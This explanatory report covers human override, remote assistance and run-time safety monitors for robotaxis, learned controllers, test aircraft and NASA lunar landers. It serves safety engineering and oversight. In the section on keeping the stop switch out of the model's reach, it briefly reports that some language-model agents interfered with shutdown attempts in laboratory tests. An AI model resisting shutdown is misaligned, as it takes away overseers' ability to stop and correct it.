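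In the five-minute, 30-second case, 30 extra assistants would clear the queue in under six minutes once they were at their desks. A software change that stretched the driving time between requests to seven minutes would also be enough, as would taking 230 cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

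### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis at about nine in the evening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, police counted more than 100 cars in a preliminary investigation and attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction". All the cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

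One passenger read on the car's screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out.

Getting out was harder for people on the ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. Some of their cars had stopped in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out and called the police instead, as a traffic officer explained in a video described in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Testing the door release on a parked car would not have revealed this problem.

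Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road in Wuhan. He told Jiemian News, for its article *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that he called customer service repeatedly without an answer while the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

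Officials do not seem to have released a fuller finding on the cause since the police's preliminary one. Industry analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop". iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and followed a rule to stop where they were, but it gives no evidence.

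Reports also conflict on whether the service resumed. Apollo Go's customer service told Jiemian News that operations had resumed, and TechNode reported a gradual return. But iFeng wrote in July that the service had been suspended since 1 April and that most of the cars were under covers in car parks.

### The same fault in one car and in a thousand

If the lost-link explanation is right, each car in Wuhan did what its designers intended. Stopping in its lane may be the least bad choice for a single car with a failed computer, but when 100 cars do it on the same evening, they block the roads that rescuers need.

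The reliability figure for one car can't be used to tell how many cars will stop at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its link and stopping on a given evening. On average, one car stops each evening, and a single roadside crew can deal with it. Now suppose the cars all depend on one server that fails on 1 evening in 1,000. Each car still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping, but when the server fails, all 1,000 stop together.

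Roadside crews, like remote assistants, can be too few when many cars stop at once. If a company has 10 crews and each needs 20 minutes to reach and clear a car, then when 100 cars stop, the first 10 get help promptly and the last 10 wait about three hours. The message on the screen in Wuhan that staff would arrive in five minutes may have been realistic for a single breakdown.

A car that can drive to the nearest safe stopping place after losing its link, as Waymo says its cars can, avoids most of this. There must still be enough places to stop, since a hundred cars may look for the same lay-by. According to iFeng, a Chinese national standard drafted in June 2026 would require the driving system to find a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

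### Police officers and firefighters

Emergency crews need a driverless car to detect them, follow their signals and move when it is in the way. If the car does none of this, they have to reach someone who can make it move.

*Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that an independent evaluation found the cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to hand signals from traffic police. But a police leader in Austin, Texas, later said that the cars often ignored hand signals and that one driverless vehicle had blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to AI Directory. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that officers had particular trouble when they signalled from motorcycles.

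Both accounts may be accurate. An evaluator can show that a car recognises a clear signal from an officer in an expected position, but police at a real incident may be half hidden, on a motorcycle or busy with something else. The Austin reports are recollections and give no failure rate, but they describe conditions that a new test should include.

Austin officers also said they had reached remote staff quickly in some cases but had waited up to three minutes in the past. Waymo did not attend the public meeting where they spoke. Its spokesperson said the company had already held the necessary discussions and answered questions from city officials.

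Fortune (2026) lists other incidents involving Waymo cars. In Los Angeles in December 2025, a car entered a crime scene and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. Another drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026, and a third blocked ambulances in Austin a month later while police dealt with an active shooter.

### Rules in California, Texas and Washington

California already regulated remote staff before the blackout. Zoox says state rules set training requirements for its assistants, and Nuro says the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. After the blackout, the DMV and the state's utilities commission said they were looking into it, and the DMV was drafting standards for remote drivers.

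AI Directory reports that the DMV planned to introduce further rules in July 2026. Companies would have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials could order them to keep their cars out of particular areas. Such an order would help in a blackout, because fewer cars would enter the dark streets and send requests for help.

The 30-second limit covers only answering the telephone. An operator may answer in 10 seconds and then need two minutes to find the right car and move it. In a blackout, a company would also miss the limit if emergency calls joined the ordinary queue, where cars in the example wait 1.6 minutes or more. The company needs separate staff for the emergency line, and an inspector should measure the time from the call until the lane is clear.

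A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation before they run commercial driverless vehicles. They must also give the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with the vehicles. Such a plan is useful evidence that a company has thought about the problem, but Austin's officers had instructions from Waymo and still found that hand signals often failed.

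No US federal standard covers remote assistance. On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions and would use its enforcement powers where necessary.

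The letter names no company and sets no measurable standard, such as a maximum time to clear a road. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) links the letter to several prominent Waymo incidents and reports that the possible penalties are unclear. Because the agency asked for meetings instead of written answers, the developers did not have to respond in public, and none appears to have published a reply.

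Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 30 July NHTSA invited comments on new guidance covering subjects including emergency crews and remote assistance. It would be the first update of the federal guidance since 2017. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, geofencing (electronic boundaries that keep cars out of an area) and enforceable performance standards.

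### Testing the whole fleet

Engineers can inject faults into one car on a track, but the failures in San Francisco and Wuhan appear only when the same disruption affects many cars, assistants and crews at once. Most testing therefore has to take place in simulation and in the control room.

To simulate a blackout, engineers could switch off every traffic light in a digital copy of the city and run the actual driving software in 1,000 virtual cars. They would count the questions the cars send each minute and send them to human assistants at the same rate. Waymo could use its recordings from 7,000 crossings with the traffic lights out to make the scenes realistic. The engineers should then add cars or slow the answers until a queue forms, because the operator needs to know how close to that point it normally runs.

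A network test could begin with a few dozen cars on a closed site. Engineers would cut the link to all of them at once and record where each stops and whether it blocks another. They also need to watch what happens when the link returns, since every car may send a help request in the same minute. In simulation, they can repeat the test with cars spread across bridges, tunnels and ring roads.

In a surge drill, a manager calls for extra assistants without warning, preferably at night, and times how long they take to fill the desks. She could also close one centre during the drill. If the extra staff take 40 minutes to arrive, they will not prevent a queue that forms in 15, so the company must be able to take cars off the road in the meantime.

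Exercises with emergency crews should include officers who have never encountered the cars as well as those the company has trained. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers by December 2025 and more than 35,000 by the time of the Austin complaints, but a count of people trained doesn't measure how fast a crew can clear a road. Ordinary passengers should take part too. They could press the emergency button while simulated calls keep the company's lines busy. Testers would record how long the passengers wait and whether they get sensible advice about getting out.

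None of the seven letters to Markey describes a simulated blackout, a simulated fleet-wide loss of contact or a surge staffing drill. The companies may run such tests privately. Markey asked about their plans for a failed connection but not about drills, and Waymo and others withheld their internal procedures as confidential.

The letters do report some related work. Waymo trains assistants on replays of real events, reassigns work automatically if a centre fails, and checks with every software release that the car still refuses unsafe paths. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, spent several days at one of its centres, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice for training and the assistant's role. Waymo's letter mentions no test of how the centres cope when cars across a whole city request help at once.

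## What changes when the controller is a learned model?

A jammed valve, a dead battery or a queue for remote assistants can defeat an override whatever software is in control. A learned controller brings further problems because engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules. MCAS on the 737 MAX followed written rules, so anyone who read them could work out that one faulty angle sensor might trigger it. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers can specify that a network should detect pedestrians, but they have no written rule that shows which ones it will miss.

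The usual software tests don't fill this gap. For crewed spacecraft, NASA asks developers to test 100% of the safety-critical code and to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. That is a demanding test of a conventional program, which consists largely of such decisions. But a neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, so processing a single camera image may run nearly every line. Developers could reach full coverage with a few images and still know little about how the network handles other images.

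### Wrong answers from healthy parts

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes how a network can be wrong even when no part of the vehicle has broken. The network may encounter a kind of object that was missing from its training data. Someone may also have altered the scene too slightly for people to notice, and the network may then give a wrong answer with very high confidence. The camera, computer and power supply still pass their self-tests, and the car does not request a takeover because it has not detected a problem.

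Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the possible effects of such errors. In their simulation, a car approaches a junction without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street, where five vehicles with right of way are coming at up to 54 km/h. The car's control program receives a list of their positions, looks for a gap and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The researchers altered this list before it reached the program, so the program worked correctly but with false information.

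Across 9,661 runs with the injection switched on and 8,695 ordinary runs, the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) were 3.09 times as high with the injection. About 1 in 100 ordinary runs ended in a collision, so the rate with the injection was roughly 3 or 4 in 100.

| False perception | What the control program received | Odds of a collision compared with ordinary runs |
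|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A list with one vehicle missing | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Nothing from a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 times |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A vehicle that did not exist | 2.23 times |
| Delay | Positions 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

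The effects behind these averages varied widely. The shorter delay had no clear effect, while the longer one tripled the odds. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left changed them significantly. The odds fell to about a quarter of normal when the false perception involved the third vehicle in the row. The researchers attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the traffic, so the figures would probably change at another junction.

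They also report that the car passed closer to other vehicles, but that result is hard to accept. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether an error would occur, with a chance of between 1% and 50%. On average, about 18% of those runs contained an error. Even if the closest distance had shrunk to zero in every one of them, the average across all the runs would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres from the ordinary 8.62 metres. The reported fall was 1.73 metres, so these runs must have differed from the ordinary ones in some other way. The collision result is more convincing, because the odds of a collision did not change clearly when errors had a 1% or 5% chance of occurring and rose to 8.53 times normal at 50%.

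The experiment took its list of vehicles from the simulator's own data, with some ordinary sensor error added, and its control program followed written rules. It used no neural network, so although it shows how much harm a false perception can do at one junction, it doesn't show how often a trained network would produce one.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Since nobody can list a network's mistakes in advance, engineers can put a simpler safeguard between the network and the actuators. This is run-time assurance, in which a separately verified monitor replaces the main controller's commands when they would breach a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several forms. The best known is the Simplex architecture, which works like this:

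1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and checks whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe.
3. If it could, the command passes to the actuators unchanged.
4. If the vehicle is about to reach the point where the backup could no longer save it, a switch disconnects the learned controller and the backup takes over.
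5. The backup keeps control until a set condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a reset by a person.

The safety limit has to lie well before the accident. In an example by Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, so no controller can stop it in time. If the brakes can slow a car at *a* metres per second squared and the wall is *d* metres away, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*), and the monitor has to act before the car exceeds it.

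The backup also needs a state in which it can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane.

The backup only has to be simple, verified and able to keep or restore safety, so it doesn't have to drive as well as the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The Boeing 777 has a conventional version of this arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main flight controller is complex, and a second controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

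*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup can also be a neural network if the system checks the backup's commands while running. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though some of the networks' commands were unsafe. The assurance then depends entirely on the checking program and its model of how the aircraft move.

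Run-time assurance has already saved a pilot, although no learned controller was involved. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is conventional software, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's response did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so it could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

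### Setting the limit

A monitor can intervene too late or too early. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) towards a stationary queue, and the backup needs 0.2 seconds to take over. The monitor uses an assumed braking rate to calculate the distance needed to stop. The real rate is 5 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. Normally, the learned driver starts to brake gently, at 3 m/s², when the queue is 70 metres away.

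| Braking rate the monitor assumes | Backup takes over at | Dry road | Wet road | Effect on a normal gentle stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 37 m | Hits the queue at 29 km/h | Hits it at 42 km/h | None |
| 5 m/s² | 44 m | Just stops | Hits it at 32 km/h | None |
| 4 m/s² | 54 m | Stops 10 m short | Just stops | None |
| 2.5 m/s² | 84 m | Stops 40 m short | Stops 30 m short | Backup brakes before the learned driver can |

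The first two limits are too loose, at least for a wet road. The last is too tight, because the backup would brake hard for every queue, which would annoy passengers and might surprise the driver behind. A limit based on 4 m/s² works in this example but leaves no margin for ice or worn brakes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model used to derive the guarantee.

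False alarms can also leave a vehicle unprotected, because pilots may switch the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From their choices, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would still work. An intervention after that limit does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. For low flying, pilots can also choose a setting with smaller margins, which gives less protection.

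A monitor with a single threshold may switch back and forth between controllers when the vehicle is near that threshold. This wears out actuators, and Nesti and colleagues warn that it can make a vehicle unstable. A common remedy is to return control to the learned model only once the vehicle is well within the threshold.

### Keeping the switch out of the model's reach

If the network decided when to hand over control, the handover would fail exactly when the network was confidently wrong. The monitor and the backup therefore need their own software and, as far as possible, their own information.

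Nesti and colleagues built such an arrangement on a single chip and tested it on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, which they treat as untrustworthy. The other part contains the monitor, the backup, and the programs that read the sensors and command the motors. A small supervising program keeps the parts separate, so a crash or a cyberattack in the first should not spread to the second. The switch also handles late outputs, a particular problem because the hardware that speeds up neural networks can have very variable delays. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the learned component on both machines. But a loss of power to the chip would disable both parts, a common-cause failure that separate software cannot prevent.

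A monitor that takes its list of obstacles from the network will not brake for a pedestrian the network has missed. Adding a second network may not help much because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, learned components are prone to shared faults. The paper recommends using different methods or different kinds of sensor, such as radar alongside a camera. Auto GCAS has an easier task, since it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. A car's monitor has to detect people and vehicles that are not on any map, so its braking calculation may be verified while its detection of obstacles is not.

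The person's override should bypass the network for the same reason. In Nesti and colleagues' arrangement, a stop button would belong with the monitor and the motor commands, where it would work even if the network had frozen or kept commanding full speed. In laboratory tests, some language-model agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Those tests aren't evidence about today's vehicle controllers, but a stop that cuts the controller's access to the actuators doesn't depend on how the controller behaves.

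Designers also have to decide whether the person or the monitor can override the other. Under the Auto GCAS requirements, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. An unconscious pilot can't do any of these, so the system could save the student while still letting conscious pilots override it.

### Safe driving towards the wrong place

A command can respect every driving limit and still be a mistake, such as one that takes a car past a stop it was supposed to make or into a closed street. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes an experiment on such faults, again in simulation. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The two researchers injected commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or fall too far behind to finish.

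The researchers tested each method of protection in 108 runs with the same traffic and faults. Their own monitor predicted the effects of a command several steps ahead. If the predicted effects included a danger or a mission that could no longer succeed, the monitor rejected the command and made the car keep its lane and slow down.

| Protection | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Average fallback activations per run |
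|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that looks ahead at driving and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The driving monitor did not help, because commands could be faulty without putting the car in immediate danger. The monitor that checked only the present state detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. Its fallback activated about 30 times per run without raising the success rate.

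Looking ahead also produced false alarms. In runs without an injected fault, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps it looked ahead. At four steps, the setting the researchers preferred, it rejected 8%. These percentages are uncertain because the success rates reported for the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few runs.

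The researchers also examined 30 failed runs of the look-ahead monitor. The fallback activated in all of them but did not prevent the failure. Traffic was dense in 21 runs, and 24 also included a failure of driving safety. Detection was late or absent in only 9, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of these failures. A car hemmed in by traffic cannot get back to a missed checkpoint by slowing down, and a person who took over at that moment would have faced the same traffic.

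The main experiment used written rules to produce the commands. In a smaller trial with a learned controller, 28% of 36 runs succeeded without a monitor and 75% with the look-ahead monitor. Each figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

### Who could step in on real flights

The best-documented vehicle with a learned controller and a person ready to take over is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test different control programs. Learned agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The two pilots aboard monitored its systems and switched between agents, but never had to take over.

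Their protection came from outside the learned software. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it installed the hardware for learned agents. Edwards Air Force Base says the pilots can also disengage the agent themselves, using a mechanism that is independent of the agent.

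Pilots still need some nerve during the handover. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip the situation seems to keep getting worse before it slowly improves. A pilot who grabs the stick in those first moments might disturb a recovery that is already working, so simulator training for such a flight should include practice in waiting. Gray said that, with the trips in place, every test was considered no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

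Twenty-one flights without a takeover show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 13% of similar flights would need one. The dogfights added nothing to the track record of the pilots' disengage switch, which went unused, like the Space Shuttle's backup. Most of the confidence in these flights comes from the much longer track record of the safety trips.

A safety pilot is always aboard when the X-62A flies autonomously, FlightGlobal reported after Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in it in May 2024. In April 2026, the school ran two more test programmes, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that HAVE HEAT used an infrared pod to find and track other aircraft. The software flew intercepts with live data from such a sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open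 autonomy testbed*. ExecutiveGov reports that HAVE HOLIDAYS tested enhanced safety protocols and that the aircraft followed AI commands without exceeding limits set by its users. Flight limits would not reveal a detection error, because the aircraft could intercept the wrong target while staying within them.

When a spacecraft has no crew, people can stop its controller only by radio. This was true in 2025, when a learned controller from the University of Würzburg turned a small satellite in orbit. While such a satellite is out of contact, a backup on board is its only protection.

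People on Earth can't override a Mars rover in real time, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. When a generative model planned drives for NASA's Perseverance rover in December 2025, people checked the plans and could reject them before the rover carried them out. During the drives, the rover's own protective software had to deal with anything that happened, such as meeting a rock that the plan had overlooked.

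### Retraining and the handover

Retraining a learned controller to improve its driving can also change when it requests a human takeover. Suppose a car issues this request whenever its network's confidence drops below 80%, and its developers have 100 recordings of difficult scenes.

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes it would handle wrongly | 50 | 20 |
| Takeover requests | 60 | 25 |
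| Wrongly handled scenes without a request | 0 | 8 |

The retrained version makes fewer than half as many mistakes and disturbs its driver less often. But in eight scenes it would make a mistake without warning, which the old version never did. A driver who has learned over months that the car always warns her would be badly prepared for those eight. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of the effect.

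Hobbs and colleagues note that run-time assurance spares engineers from verifying the monitor and backup again when the main controller changes, because the safety argument never relied on that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

Retraining can change how often the backup has to act. For example, if each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a backup that fails once in 10,000 activations, and the network triggers it once a month in each car, the fleet can expect 1.2 failures a year. If a retrained network drives closer to the limit and triggers the backup every week, the fleet can expect 5.2 failures a year, even though the backup hasn't changed.

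Some designs retrain the network while the vehicle is operating. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex design as one in which the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. The paper's own version can retrain the network and then return control to it. Phan and colleagues tried this version on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. A supervisor who has just learned what the old network got wrong would need to know that retraining has changed it, and nobody will have tested how she works with the new one.

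When a model is retrained before release, developers can replay recorded scenes through the old and new versions, in addition to running the takeover tests that any update requires. They should list every scene in which only the old version requested a takeover, and someone should check whether the new version handled each one correctly. A lower total number of requests doesn't show this, because requests fall both when the car handles more scenes correctly and when it fails to detect that it is handling them badly.

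## Must there be a manual path at all?

Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi have no steering wheel or pedals, so retraining their software cannot leave a driver waiting for a takeover request that never comes. Removing the driver eliminates human delays and mistakes in taking over, but it also removes one way of dealing with faults that nobody foresaw. NASA, by contrast, requires that the crew be able to fly by hand any spacecraft that carries its astronauts. In 2026, NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the company's Moon lander, a version of its Starship rocket, would meet that requirement.

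### What NASA requires

NASA calls its approval of a spacecraft for crews "human-rating". *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) sets out the technical rules, which NASA carried over unchanged from an older document. The rules do not distinguish between conventional and learned software.

Under Requirement 4.4.2, the crew must be able to override high-level software, including an automatic abort or change of mode, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means death or permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either.

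Under Requirement 4.5.1, the crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and its attitude (the direction it points). NASA makes an exception for the climb through the Earth's atmosphere if engineers have determined that the limits on stress and heat cancel the benefit of manual control. In roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), a rocket has to stay close to a planned path and angle that usually only the guidance computer can work out, and a pilot who can only copy the computer's instructions adds nothing. The rule also doesn't apply to a capsule hanging from parachutes, which nobody can steer. NASA lists no exception for landing on the Moon.

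NASA prefers manual control to run through an independent flight control system that bypasses whatever has failed. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance, which decides where to go, and give their own commands to the flight control system, which operates the engines and thrusters. Choosing among options that the guidance offers does not count, so a lander whose crew could only pick from a list of computer-selected landing sites would fail the requirement. A lander that meets only the minimum could still leave its crew unable to control it if the flight control system failed, because their commands would pass through that system.

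### The evidence for certification

NASA's administrator must certify a spacecraft before its first flight with a crew. The programme's managers and NASA's independent technical authorities decide how the design will satisfy the override requirement. The managers record this decision in a certification plan and must then deliver the evidence the plan requires.

Some of that evidence comes from pilots, who rate how the spacecraft handles on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A craft without control failures must score 3 or better, but NASA may accept worse ratings after a failure or for an especially difficult manoeuvre. That is realistic, but a crew is most likely to take over after a failure, and good ratings for a healthy craft don't cover those flights. Engineers also have to check in a cockpit that the windows, cameras and displays give the crew enough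 information to fly.

A human error analysis must show that at least one accidental action by the crew or a ground controller would not cause a catastrophe, even after any single system has failed. NASA also limits the chance of losing the crew. For the first two Artemis landings, the limits were about 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. NASA does not accept the calculated chance alone as proof of safety, and ground and flight test data must support it.

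### Starship and Blue Moon

NASA has hired two companies to build lunar landers. SpaceX's Starship lander is 171 feet (52 metres) tall, and Blue Origin's Blue Moon is about 53 feet (16 metres). The agency's auditors, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reviewed both in their March 2026 report, *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*.

In a passage quoted by ArcaMax, the auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the company was "meeting the intent" of the manual control requirement. The auditors called manual control a key element of certification and part of an essential strategy for keeping the crew alive. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, published later, shows that the disagreement is about the crew's ability to override the automation during descent.

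NASA was already tracking the matter as a risk, and the risk was getting worse. The auditors were particularly concerned about the critical design review, where engineers examine a detailed design before the company commits to building it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes their warning that, without a solution by then, automation might become the only way to land. The alternative would be a late design change, which could delay the mission. The auditors thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, which is formal permission not to meet a requirement. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* quotes their view that the result could be a crew less able to intervene and, at worst, the loss of the crew or the mission.

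Blue Origin had not yet made key decisions about manual control, so although it was not in a dispute, its lander was not evidence that the requirement was easy to meet.

NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* says NASA would be unable to rescue astronauts from space or the lunar surface after a catastrophic event.

### The Crew Dragon waiver

NASA had granted SpaceX a manual control waiver before, for the Crew Dragon capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. By then, SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years, so engineers could study how the automation behaved on real flights without a crew aboard. Crew Dragon has since docked automatically every time, according to ArcaMax.

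NASA OIG counts 12 completed crewed missions since Crew Dragon's certification in 2020. From 12 successes, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the automation would fail to dock on fewer than about 22% of similar flights. The cargo record therefore matters, but engineers can combine it with the crewed record only where the software, sensors and manoeuvres are alike.

The Starship lander will not have years of cargo landings behind it. SpaceX has to land one on the Moon without a crew first, but a system that failed 19 times in 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. NASA would need 119 successes in a row to show from landings alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure was below 1 in 40. Nobody will fly that many, so most of the evidence has to come from simulations and ground tests, with or without a manual path.

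The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers. NASA agreed, according to SpacePolicyOnline, but the review does not commit it to refusing another waiver.

### What has happened since March 2026

At the time of the audit, the critical design reviews were due in July 2026 for Blue Origin and August for SpaceX, according to New Space Economy. *NASA's Human Landing System*, a set of slides by NASA's lander programme manager, Creech, includes such a review in Blue Origin's schedule for late 2026 to early 2028, which suggests Blue Origin had not yet held it. SpaceX's schedule shows none. Neither NASA nor SpaceX seems to have announced the outcome of a review or an agreement on manual control.

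NASA has meanwhile moved the first landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV, in 2028. The Artemis III crew will now only practise docking in Earth orbit. In October 2026, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reported that they would enter a Blue Origin test lander and then dock with a Starship that has no crew cabin. Nobody will be able to fly that Starship from inside. Unless NASA adds another crewed test, the first astronauts to use any manual controls on Starship in space would do so at the Moon.

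NASA intends to choose the lander for Artemis IV as late as possible. This preserves an alternative if one company falls behind, but crews would have less time to practise on the lander they will use. The Space Review reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already warned in 2025 that delays to Starship might leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on its controls. According to CNN's *The most complicated launch campaign ever*, Starship had recently completed its first orbital test flight, and Blue Moon had not flown.

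The uncrewed test landers will also be lighter than the crewed ones, because NASA does not require them to carry life support, an airlock or, in Starship's case, the elevator that takes the crew down to the surface. A lander that is 10% lighter accelerates 11% faster at the same thrust, so engineers will have to correct the flight data before using it to build a simulator for pilots.

### What the Apollo landings prove

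The auditors point out that crews used manual control on all six Apollo landings. That record shows that people can land a spacecraft on the Moon by hand, but not that the automation would have crashed each time. Rambler's *У NASA и SpaceX возникли разногласия по управлению лунным модулем* notes that Apollo flew most of the descent automatically and that the astronauts took over for the final part. They would have taken over whether or not the automation was working properly.

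Apollo's conventional guidance also couldn't detect boulders. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was taking him towards rough ground and flew on to a smoother place. A modern lander may be able to detect such hazards and divert by itself. The case for a pilot depends on how well the lander does this near the lunar south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees but NASA requires landers to tolerate only 8.

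A Starship pilot would have a worse view of the landing site than Armstrong had. The cabin sits above an elevator platform about 115 feet (35 metres) off the ground, so the crew would probably need cameras or other sensors to judge the surface directly below them. If the guidance used the same sensors, a blinded camera could disable both automatic and manual landing.

Manual control is also worth much less if the crew learn of the danger late. Suppose a lander is 100 metres up and sinking at 5 metres per second when the pilot sees a boulder and decides to move 50 metres sideways. She has 20 seconds. If she accelerates for half that time and brakes for the other half, she needs a sideways acceleration of 4*d*/*t*², where *d* is the distance and *t* is the total time. That comes to 0.5 m/s², and in the Moon's weak gravity the lander would have to lean about 17 degrees to achieve it. With only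 10 seconds left, she would need four times the acceleration and a lean of 51 degrees, a desperate manoeuvre in a 52-metre lander. She could instead stop the descent and hover, if enough propellant remained, or abort the landing.

Unforeseen faults are a better reason to keep a manual path. NASA acknowledges that nobody can easily prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, and it requires some means of limiting the harm. A person may be able to limit it without understanding the fault, as Armstrong did on Gemini 8 when he shut down a whole thruster system. But the crew still needs working thrusters and accurate information about what the craft is doing. Starliner's astronauts lacked enough working thrusters, and the pilots of Air France 447 lost reliable speed readings.

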